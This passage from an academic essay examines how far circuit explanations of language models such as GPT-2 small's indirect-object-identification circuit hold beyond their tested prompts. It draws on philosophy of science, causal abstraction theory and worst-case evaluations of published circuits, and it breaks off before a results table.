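A claim with a limited domain can take two forms. One builds the limits into the claim, as in "If a prompt comes from the 15 templates, GPT-2 small suppresses the repeated name." The other states the claim without the condition and specifies separately where it holds. The two forms look equivalent. Earman and colleagues advise writing the full condition into the law, as the first form does. Woodward prefers the second for several reasons.

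First, adding a condition to a claim can remove its exceptions without explaining them. Physicists expect general relativity to break down below the Planck length, the tiny distance at which quantum effects on gravity become important. Adding "above the Planck length" to its equations might remove every exception, but it wouldn't predict what happens below that length or better explain why the sun bends starlight. A better theory would work both above and below it. The van der Waals equation is a modest example of this kind of improvement. It adds terms for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, so it still works in some conditions where the ideal gas law fails. The condition "if a prompt comes from the 15 templates" is like the Planck length condition because it removes exceptions without predicting anything about other prompts.

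Woodward also argues that scientists usually discover the limits of a generalization after they have started using it. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each gene in a pair has a 0.5 probability of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. The geneticist L. C. Dunn found a gene variant in house mice, associated with having no tail, that breaks this rule. Mendel's law gave no reason to expect this exception. Similarly, the rule "throw out the repeated name" gives no reason to suspect that it might stop working in a sentence with a different structure.

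Finally, the two forms require different knowledge. To use a generalization in an explanation, we need to know that the case is inside its domain, but not exactly where the domain ends. Nineteenth-century physicists used Maxwell's equations successfully without knowing that they fail at the quantum scale. If the boundary were part of the equations, those physicists couldn't have stated them correctly. Woodward adds that a vague boundary does little harm in a description of the domain, since we can often tell that a case is well inside it. If the vague boundary is part of the generalization, he argues, the generalization has no definite content.

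As I read Woodward, the IOI circuit can explain why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" on one of Wang and colleagues' prompts even though nobody has mapped the circuit's limits. But this offers less protection than it might appear to.

The domain has to be fixed before the test, because shrinking it after every failure amounts to adding exceptions to the claim. Restricting the domain also doesn't help with exceptions inside it, such as the model's occasional errors on the templates. To allow for those, the claim has to be about averages or include an error term like $U$.

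### Mechanisms and shields

Some philosophers require more of an explanation than invariance. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the ideal gas law doesn't explain why a heated gas expands, because it only describes the regularity. The explanation has to come from the parts of the system and what they do. The "new mechanists", a group that includes Stuart Glennan and Carl Craver, developed this idea mostly from cases in biology. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal definition in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

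A mechanism is a mechanism for a particular phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. If the phenomenon is GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John", the mechanism can leave out the parts that make the model produce a name at all. It has to include them if the phenomenon is that the model answers "Mary".

The definition doesn't require a mechanism to work regularly. Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, give the examples of neurotransmitter release, which works roughly 10% of the time, and a rusty chainsaw that hardly ever starts. They judge a mechanism by how it works when it does work. By this standard, a circuit that operates on very few prompts is still a mechanism. But predicting the model's behaviour also requires knowing when the circuit operates.

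Nancy Cartwright (1999), in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, argued that regularities come from *nomological machines*, which are stable arrangements of parts that produce regular behaviour when they run repeatedly in a suitable environment. The sun and one planet form such a machine, which produces an elliptical orbit as long as no other large body comes near. Cartwright calls this condition *shielding*. Uranus departed from its predicted orbit because it was not shielded from Neptune, which astronomers had not yet discovered.

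In *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (2014), Pemberton and Cartwright conclude that the laws these machines generate are "both local and fragile". They describe a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers money and taught them about nutrition, after which child malnutrition fell markedly. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law controlled the family's money and men did the shopping, so mothers had a different role in feeding the family.

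A template is somewhat like a laboratory shield. It keeps out things that might disturb the mechanism, such as third names, quotations and earlier paragraphs, and it puts the two names in predictable places. If the circuit fails on other text, something may have disturbed it, as Neptune disturbed Uranus, or the heads may no longer be arranged in the same way. The weights are the same on every prompt, but the model recomputes which positions each head attends to, so a head could be present without having its usual role, like the mothers in Bangladesh.

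The reference distribution is harder to regard as a shield, because a shield only keeps things out. Wang and colleagues' averages keep out the information about which name was repeated, but they still supply the information that a name comes next. A matched reference distribution is therefore partly a shield and partly a component of the machine.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by writing a circuit's run as $M_{S,a}$, where $S$ specifies the retained components and $a$ is the type of ablation (resampling, mean or zero) applied to the rest. If a circuit reproduced the behaviour under all three, we could be more confident that it didn't depend on one particular set of replacement values, though this wouldn't show that it worked on other prompts.

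The mechanism researchers find may also depend on which examples they choose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuit discovery as unstable because different examples of the same concept can yield a substantially different circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that fast approximation methods add their own noise, so some of this variation may come from the search rather than from the model using different mechanisms.

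### Breadth and guidance

Researchers can improve a claim with a limited domain by making it hold in a wider range of circumstances or by making it tell users more about what those circumstances are. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, call the first property of a generalization *breadth* and the second *guidance*.

Their main example is a gene that makes people take risks. The claim "This gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and have somewhere to do it. "This gene causes risk-taking" is broader because it also covers reckless driving. "Where bungee-jumping is available, this gene causes bungee-jumping" is no broader than the original claim, but it gives more guidance about where the claim applies.

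A reader can't tell from the unqualified IOI claim which prompts it covers. Adding "on the 15 templates" specifies the prompts but doesn't broaden the claim. To say something broader, researchers would need a different claim, perhaps that the same heads steer the model away from many kinds of repeated words, and evidence for it.

Sometimes one has to choose between a claim that covers more cases and one that is safer to act on. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and harms others, with no practical way to predict which. "The treatment causes recovery" covers more of the cures, but "the treatment causes recovery in patients with the first variant" is safer to act on. Someone looking for general patterns in how a model handles names might accept a broad claim with some unknown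 exceptions, but someone who plans to switch off an attention head in a working system has more reason to want the safer claim.

Guidance may seem to conflict with Woodward's advice to keep the limits out of the generalization. I think the conflict is smaller than it looks, because

 a separate description of the domain gives just as much guidance to anyone who reads it. The practical risk is that people repeat the claim and leave the description behind.

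Knowing the mechanism can also help us predict when it will fail, which a list of tested prompts can't do. Blanchard and colleagues point out that once we know how a signal crosses the gap between two neurons, we also know what could stop it, such as a faulty channel in the first cell or a drug occupying the receptors on the second. Similarly, the three steps of the IOI algorithm require one name that occurs only once, so we would expect the weaker preference for Mary that Wang and colleagues found when a prompt repeated both names.

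### Can a very narrow account explain anything?

Woodward distinguishes invariance from *scope*, the number of systems or kinds of system to which a generalization applies. This distinction is the basis of his answer to a possible objection, that an account which holds on only 15 sentence frames summarizes an experiment without explaining how the model works. A force law that only one spring in the universe obeyed could still explain how hard that spring pulls, because it would show how the force changes with the extension. Finding more springs of the same kind wouldn't improve the explanation. So the fact that the IOI circuit describes a single model is no objection to it.

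Woodward also discusses a study of how coverage in the *Manchester Union Leader*, a New Hampshire newspaper, related to election results between 1960 and 1972. A change from below-average to above-average coverage was associated with a 22 percent increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. Nobody expects that figure to apply to other newspapers, or even to this one if it had started endorsing liberals. But if changing the coverage would have changed the vote in New Hampshire in those years, the coverage helps to explain the results there.

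The objection is stronger as a complaint that mechanisms with a limited range give shallow explanations. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's speed depends on the position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road. The relationship might be very exact, but a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug would change it. The principles of engine design still hold under all these changes and also explain why the pedal relationship fails. Woodward accepts that the pedal position explains the car's speed on the flat road, but considers the explanation shallow.

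For Woodward, the engine principles are deeper than the pedal relationship because they hold under a wider range of changes. A description of the engine's parts that was accurate only on flat, dry roads would have much the same weakness as the pedal relationship. A circuit describes a language model's internal parts, but that description may likewise be accurate only on one template, in which case naming 26 heads adds detail without necessarily adding depth.

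How much a narrow range matters also depends on which changes fall outside it. Economists worry a great deal if a relationship breaks down when people get new information, but not if their models of choice would fail after brain surgery. Woodward thinks researchers in each science learn from experience which changes their generalizations should hold under. For language models, ordinary changes of wording are an obvious candidate, because users make them all the time, whereas nobody sets a head's output to zero in normal use. A circuit account that held under rewording but failed under zero ablation would therefore explain more of what people want to know than one that did the reverse.

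## What it means for an account to be correct over a set of inputs

To compare how widely two circuit accounts hold, we need to define "hold." In the simplest definition, an account holds over a set of inputs if the circuit and the model give the same output on every input in the set.

### Agreement over a domain

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, such as its logit difference, and let $C(x)$ be the output when only the circuit runs normally. The circuit agrees exactly with the model over a domain $D$ if

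$$M(x) = C(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

Exact agreement is usually too strict, so one can instead require that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$.

The notation $C(x)$ omits the replacement values for the ablated components. If those values come from another input $r$, the circuit's output is $C(x; r)$, and we need to specify a set of inputs for $x$ and another for $r$. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define agreement over each set separately. A circuit is *input-robust* if, with the replacement values fixed, it stays within $\delta$ of the model for every input in a continuous region. It is *patching-robust* if, on each of a fixed list of inputs, it stays within $\delta$ for all the replacement values that inputs in a region can produce. A circuit can have one property without the other. Hadad and colleagues worked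 with image models, where a region can be all the images within a small distance of a given one. They found that even tiny changes to an image could break the agreement between the model and circuits found by ordinary sampling. It is less clear what would count as a tiny change to a sentence.

Language-model researchers usually average over samples instead. The expected divergence between circuit and model is

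$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; r \sim R}\big[\,d\big(M(x),\, C(x; r)\big)\big]$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs and $R$ is the reference distribution. For IOI, $D$ is the 15 templates filled with random names, and $R$ is the same templates with three unrelated names. $D$ is now a distribution, so it matters how often each input occurs as well as which inputs are in it. A single exception refutes a claim about every input but hardly changes an average.

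Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of 100 prompts. Circuit A matches it on 95 of them and gives −3 on the other five, where it favors the wrong name as strongly as the model favors the right one. Circuit B gives 2.7 on every prompt.

| Measure | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means (faithfulness) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean squared difference | 1.80 | 0.09 |
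| Largest difference | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Prompts where circuit and model pick the same name | 95 | 100 |

Both circuits get almost the same faithfulness score as the IOI circuit did in Nainani and colleagues' test. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt doesn't necessarily distinguish them, since the mean absolute difference is also the same for both. Circuit A's five failures might have something in common, such as a quotation in the prompt. Its faithfulness would then be −1 on prompts with quotations and 0 on a set where half the prompts had them.

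### Causal abstraction

A circuit can match the model's outputs even if the researchers have misdescribed its internal steps. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out a theory for testing the steps too. They treat the network and the proposed algorithm as *causal models*, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. The algorithm is a correct account of the network if every intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

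Their main example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $Y_1$ (does the first pair match?), then $Y_2$ (does the second?), then checks whether $Y_1 = Y_2$. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons stores $Y_1$. An *interchange intervention* tests this in three steps:

1. Run the network on a *base* input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False.
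2. Run it on a *source* input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match, and save the neurons' values.
3. Run the base input again with the saved values in place. The algorithm now has two pairs that don't match and answers True, so the network should as well.

This is activation patching with a prediction attached, and Geiger and colleagues propose using the two terms as synonyms. Their general condition is

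$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $H$ is the algorithm, and "Solve" gives the values of all the variables. The function $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The condition has to hold for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate.

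The equation implicitly depends on a set of inputs in several places. Running the network on an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so the choice of inputs is part of the choice of interventions. The source inputs determine which values a researcher can patch in. The translation $\tau$ also depends on the inputs, because in this kind of test researchers build it by running the network and recording which activations go with which values of the algorithm. It is undefined for activations that none of the inputs produces.

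With three shapes there are only $3^4 = 81$ inputs, which give $81^2 = 6{,}561$ pairs of base and source, or $81^3 = 531{,}441$ combinations if $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ come from different sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that satisfies the condition in every case. A language model has too many inputs to list, so researchers sample them and report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

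That proportion depends on the sampling distribution, which the theory doesn't supply. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory also doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. Geiger and colleagues see this flexibility as useful, since safety might require a perfectly faithful account on some inputs while errors elsewhere matter less.

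Their treatment of circuits is more explicit about inputs. They define a circuit as sufficient for a behaviour, which they represent as a function defined only on some inputs. If a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and runs an input outside the behaviour's domain, the high-level model returns a symbol for "undefined". To state in this formalism that a circuit performs IOI, a researcher therefore has to decide which prompts count as IOI.

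Whether an account is correct also depends on which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that most interpretability papers use linear ones, on the hypothesis that models encode features linearly. Without some restriction, a translation for a finite set of inputs could just list the desired label for each activation vector. The labels would be right on those inputs whatever the network was doing, and the list would be useless on any others.

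### Four rules that agree on two inputs

Take a network that receives two bits and returns one. We test it only on (0,0) and (1,1), and it returns 0 and 1. Exactly four rules fit:

| Input | AND | OR | Copy the first bit | Copy the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Testing (0,1) as well would leave two rules, and testing (1,0) would then decide between them. In general, there are $2^{2^n}$ rules for $n$ bits, and testing $k$ different inputs leaves $2^{2^n - k}$ of them. With ten bits and 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs tested, almost 17 million rules still fit.

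Interventions can distinguish the four rules without new inputs if the network stores the two bits in different places. With (0,0) as the base and (1,1) as the source, patching only the first bit leaves the network with a 1 and a 0, so AND and "copy the second bit" give 0 while the other two rules give 1. Patching only the second bit gives 1 under OR and "copy the second bit" and 0 under the other two. The two results together identify the rule.

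Other interventions don't distinguish the four rules. Patching both bits at once recreates the ordinary run on (1,1), where all four rules agree. Patching the output neuron copies the source's answer under every rule. So a researcher could run many interchange interventions, get 100% accuracy, and still not know which rule the network follows.

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads' two signals always agree on the original templates, just as the two bits are always equal. Wang and colleagues therefore had to reverse the signals separately.

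### The foundational puzzle

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, uses a network of this kind to argue against causal abstraction itself. The network copies its first input bit, $X_1$, to an intermediate variable, $X_3$, and then copies $X_3$ to the output, $X_5$. The second input bit, $X_2$, has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are again (0,0) and (1,1).

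The proposed account is a chain of three variables, $Y_1 \rightarrow Y_2 \rightarrow Y_3$, in which each variable copies the one before. The post matches $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ to $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_5$, although $X_1$ would be the natural match for $Y_1$. In this account the irrelevant bit $X_2$ causes the output, but the account still passes the test. For example, if the input is (0,0) and we set $X_3$ to 1, the network outputs 1 and its translated values are (0,1,1). Setting $Y_2$ to 1 in the chain also gives (0,1,1). The other cases work too, because $X_2$ has the same value as $X_1$ on every tested input. The account fails only on a mixed input such as (1,0), where it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

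The post's author thinks the account was already wrong about (0,0) and (1,1), and that (1,0) only reveals the error. On this view, interpretability is meant to find out how a network computes its outputs, and then perhaps to use that knowledge to predict its behavior on new inputs, so matching the outputs on a fixed list isn't enough. The author doubts there is an easy fix, and sees the puzzle as a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as a source of mechanistic understanding.

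One commenter replied that any account depends on assumptions about the inputs. For any account that is valid on $n$ inputs, we can construct a network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on one more. For instance, it could read a label attached to each input, ignore labels 1 to $n$, and change its answer for label $n+1$. If failure on an excluded input showed that an account was wrong, no account of such a network tested on those $n$ inputs could be safe. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but answered that the puzzle is mainly about misdescribing the mechanism, not about generalization.

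Another commenter defended narrow explanations, arguing that models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to break them. The commenter thought an explanation of the typical case was still worth having, so the account should state the condition $x_1 = x_2$. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the account a good explanation of the mechanism. This reply resembles Woodward's complaint about adding "above the Planck length" to general relativity.

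The author seems to be right about this network, but the fact that the account crediting the second bit fails on (1,0) isn't enough to show it. Another network could copy its second bit except on (1,0), where a separate component takes over and outputs 1. The same account would also fail on (1,0) for that network, but it would correctly describe what happens on (0,0) and (1,1). To tell the two networks apart, a researcher has to run one of the permitted inputs and overwrite only the stored second bit, which changes the output of the second network but not the first.

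A causal claim about a narrow set of inputs may need interventions that put the network into states those inputs don't produce, so the range of interventions has to be specified separately from the set of inputs. This experiment, for example, puts the network into a state that neither permitted input produces. A strict defender of narrow domains could object to that, but the same objection would rule out the barometer experiment, which also separates things that normally vary together.

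### Checking each step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes causal abstraction because in practice its users rely on interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only outputs and doesn't directly check that the internal states match. The paper instead proposes a set of axioms adapted from a method for analysing computer programs.

Their approach divides the network and a human-readable program into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates the symbols back into activations. The four main axioms require that:

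1. After any number of steps, the network's translated state equals the program's state.
2. Each single step of the program, given the network's translated state before that step, produces the network's translated state after it.
3. The output stays the same if the program carries out the first $i$ steps and the network does the rest.
4. The output stays the same if the program carries out only step $i$.

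Each one has to hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for inputs drawn from a distribution $D$. The first, for example, is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\alpha_i(t_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_0(x))\big] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $t_i$ and $h_i$ are the first $i$ steps of the network and the program. Testing single steps doesn't replace testing sequences, because errors can build up. If each of ten steps fails on a different 2% of inputs, the sequence can fail on 20%, and with fifty steps the same reasoning guarantees nothing.

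One can estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting violations on a test set and calculating a confidence interval. With no violations in 1,000 inputs, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 0.4%. But that upper bound applies only to inputs drawn from $D$.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of two conditions to be true, and the model predicts whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies them all. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. They concluded that its early layers parse the formula into clauses and its later layers check possible assignments. Checking assignments is feasible with at most five variables, which have no more than 32 assignments, but fifty variables would have more than a quadrillion. This limit matters little here because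 the model was trained only on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, so $D$ covers everything it learned to do. For GPT-2 small and IOI, the researchers chose a $D$ that covers only a tiny part of what the model can do.

The axioms don't solve the foundational puzzle, because the account that credits the wrong bit satisfies all four with $\varepsilon = 0$. Each axiom compares the network and the program on the same input, and on (0,0) and (1,1) the irrelevant bit always equals the relevant one. Interchange interventions on the separate bits would reveal the mistake, because they mix values from two inputs.

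### How many accounts survive

Adding inputs eliminates some candidate circuits, but several can remain even when the domain includes every possible input. Hadad and colleagues give a small example with six components, whose outputs the network combines by XOR (the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1):

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2$$

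The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, and $v_6$ is always 0. So the network just returns $x_2$. There are $2^6 = 64$ subsets of the components, which makes it easy to check every candidate circuit:

| Inputs tested | Subsets that match the network | Smallest matching circuits |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,1) | 32 | $v_1$ alone, $v_2$ alone or $v_3$ alone |
| Also (0,1) | 16 | $v_1$ alone |
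| All four | 16 | $v_1$ alone |

Adding (0,1) to the test set eliminates half of the remaining candidates, but then adding (1,0) eliminates none, so a larger test set is not always more demanding. With only the first two inputs, a preference for small circuits leaves three tied, and two of them compute the wrong bit.

Even with all four inputs, the matching circuits include $v_1$ alone and the pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$, two circuits that share no components. Hadad and colleagues use the example to distinguish several meanings of "minimal". The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ stops working if we remove any single component, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a working circuit. Removing components one at a time can therefore end at a circuit three times as large as necessary.

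Choosing the smallest circuit gives a unique answer here, though perhaps not the one we want. In the full network, flipping any of the six components flips the output, so an account that mentions only $v_1$ leaves out five components that can affect the result. But flipping $v_4$ without $v_5$ creates a state that no input produces. The account that mentions only $v_1$ is complete if we care only about ordinary runs, but not if we want to predict the effects of arbitrary interventions.

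Small networks trained to compute XOR are also easy to search exhaustively, but several different subcircuits can reproduce all four correct answers. In one set of experiments, adding noise to the inputs made all the candidates match the full network less closely, but didn't clearly separate the best two. Stretched inputs, such as (0,10) in place of (0,1), didn't separate them either. After training with almost no noise, the candidates differed more, but one did better on noisy inputs and another on stretched ones. This is perhaps not surprising, since training on four exact points does little to determine what the network does between and beyond them.

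Interventions did slightly better. Changing neurons that the candidates shared with the full network, within their normal range of values, favoured one of the two leading candidates by a small margin. Setting neurons outside a candidate circuit to extreme values broke every candidate. Under Hadad and colleagues' definition of patching-robustness, that last result would count only if some input in the chosen region could produce such values.

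## Testing published circuits on hard and altered prompts

A circuit with a good average score can still produce different outputs from the full model on particular prompts. In 2024, two groups searched for such prompts using circuits that other researchers had published. One group looked for the worst cases among prompts of the original kind, while the other changed the prompts so that the published explanation predicted the wrong answer. Both groups used small models, but researchers still debate the questions they raised.

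### The worst cases within a task

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the IOI, *greater-than* and *docstring* circuits. The first two come from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLP blocks. Given a Python function and an unfinished description of its parameters, it names the next parameter.

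For each task they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts and combined every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. They then ran the circuit on the clean prompt, while every connection outside the circuit carried its value from the corrupted prompt. They compared the result with the full model's output using the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{KL}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

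where $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. The divergence is 0 if the two outputs are identical. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of $D$ means that the circuit gives that token a probability of $e^{-D}$, which is 50% for a divergence of 0.7 and less than 1% for a divergence of 5. Unlike the logit difference, this measure covers the whole vocabulary, so it also registers a circuit that stops producing names altogether.

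The IOI circuit had a mean divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. The greater-than circuit did better, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Divergence was high in those cases because they combine a late year such as 1694, which allows only five answers, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any answer.

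The worst IOI pair used the clean prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the whole sample by object, the circuit again did especially badly on these two romantic objects. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but activate for romantic objects. This is speculation, and they did not look for those parts. The other four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball. All ten had a woman's and a man's name in the clean prompt and three men's names in the corrupted one, so the names may matter too.

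In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to answer "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it.

The exact sizes of the IOI divergences may be unreliable. For two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely token was the correct name, yet the reported divergences were 13.50 and 13.35. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top token must have a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the full model is almost certain of that same token, the divergence should be at most about $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$. Either the reported outputs or the reported divergences seem to be wrong for those pairs.

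### Did the choice of pairs cause the failures?

In the dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso started from, a corrupted IOI prompt has the same place and object as its clean partner, and only the names differ. They mixed prompts freely, so a prompt about a basketball in a house could be paired with one about a drink in a garden. One might object that they tested the circuit under conditions it was never meant to handle.

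They give three reasons for the freer mixing. The published explanation involves finding names, detecting duplicates and suppressing them, none of which depends on the place or object. The model also doesn't need the extra ablated information to complete the task. Finally, all the prompts still follow the same restrictive template.

This is a good defence if the aim is to test the verbal explanation. If "throw out the repeated name" fully explains the circuit, a basketball shouldn't matter. The defence is less convincing for a test of the faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported, because they compared only the logits of the two names. Changing "Tiffany" to "them" produces a large KL divergence but may leave the preference for Tiffany over Sean intact. However, the averages they used to test their circuit also mixed places and objects within a template, so the free mixing departs less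 from the original work than it first appears to.

To their credit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran the test with another million pairs, matched as in the original datasets:

| Circuit | Mean, freely mixed | Maximum, freely mixed | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

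Matching the pairs removes almost nine-tenths of the IOI circuit's mean divergence, so the objection is largely right about the averages, but it doesn't account for the worst cases. In one matched prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favours "Jacob", the mistake the circuit is supposed to prevent. Seven of the ten worst matched pairs again involved a kiss or a necklace.

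The failures also extend beyond a few unusual prompts. On 5% of the matched IOI pairs, the divergence was above 1.65. If the model gives one answer all of its probability, a divergence that high means the circuit gives that answer less than 20%.

Later researchers have mostly dealt with the pairing problem by fixing the pairs in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, assigns each prompt its own corrupted prompts because the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. The benchmark's private IOI test set also contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which is useful because the dataset in the 2024 test had only eight objects.

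### How many samples bound a percentile

Sampling can find bad cases but can't rule out worse ones. It can put an upper limit on how common worse cases are, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many samples this takes.

Suppose a researcher wants an upper bound on $x_p$, the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence. They draw $n$ independent pairs, sort the divergences from smallest to largest, and take the $k$-th value, where $k = \lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$ and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. This value is too low only if at least $k$ of the samples fall below $x_p$. Each sample does so with probability $p$, so the number below $x_p$ follows a binomial distribution. The chance that the bound is valid is therefore

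$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \geq x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}(k-1;\, n,\, p)$$

where $\hat{x}_p$ is the $k$-th value and $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the probability of getting at most $k-1$ samples below $x_p$.

For the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01, 1,282 samples are enough for 95% confidence. Since $0.96 \times 1{,}282 = 1{,}230.72$, the researcher takes the 1,231st smallest value. On average, about 1,218 samples fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8, and 1,231 or more fall below it only about 5% of the time. The researcher can then be 95% confident that no more than 5% of pairs have a divergence above the 1,231st value.

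A margin of 0.04 reduces the requirement to 59 samples. The bound is then the largest value in the sample, and it fails only if all 59 values fall below the true percentile, which has a probability of $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$. But the largest value may be far above the percentile, so the bound is looser.

The formula requires independent samples, but the million freely mixed pairs aren't independent because each prompt appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore conservatively count them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 92% confidence with the same margin of 0.01.

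A percentile bound also doesn't limit how badly the circuit does on the remaining 5% of pairs, and it applies only to the distribution that the researcher sampled. The paper gives the example of Mary having secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb, and sampling more prompts with eight harmless objects can't show what would happen in that case. Hadad and colleagues avoid leaving 5% of cases uncovered by joining an image model and its circuit into one network with a shared input, so that a verification program can try to prove that the circuit is input-robust over a whole region.

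### Whether bad scores on single prompts are benign

Miller and colleagues, who found the enormous faithfulness scores on individual prompts for the IOI circuit, urged researchers to report worst cases as well as averages. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that this variation across prompts is "largely benign".

A circuit's faithfulness score on one prompt can look disastrous just because the model barely responds to the change between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The score is the circuit's effect divided by the model's, where the effect is how much the preference for the right answer changes between the two prompts. If the model's effect is 0.60 and the circuit's is 0.40, the ratio is 0.67, which looks reasonable. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but the ratio is 21.

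Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and another small model, on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. Prompts with extreme ratios usually had a model effect close to zero, and the difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They also found that when the model's effect is weak, the contributions of the most important connections shrink more than those of the others. A circuit of a fixed size then leaves out a larger share of the total, which makes the ratio worse.

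A denominator near zero seems a good explanation for the scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It doesn't explain the matched IOI failures, because the KL divergence has no such denominator, and a circuit that answers "Jacob" where the model answers "Stephen" is plainly doing something different from the model. Wu and colleagues didn't use the KL divergence in their own tests because it gave them numerical problems.

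### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

The romantic objects were a surprise because nothing in the IOI explanation suggests they should cause trouble. Nainani and colleagues instead used the explanation to design prompts on which the algorithm it describes should fail. Their *DoubleIO* prompts insert a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink. Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that discards every repeated name has none left to output. *TripleIO* prompts add another remark about Mary, who then appears three times to John's two. Nainani and colleagues assumed that the algorithm suppresses the most repeated name, so they expected it to answer "John" here. The three steps as published would discard both names, and neither reading gives the correct answer, "Mary".

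Wang and colleagues had already tried prompts very like DoubleIO on the full model. It preferred John on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. To check that the extra sentence wasn't to blame, they made it mention John instead of Mary, and the error rate was only 0.4%. But they didn't run the circuit on these prompts. Nainani and colleagues did, with 200 prompts of each type:

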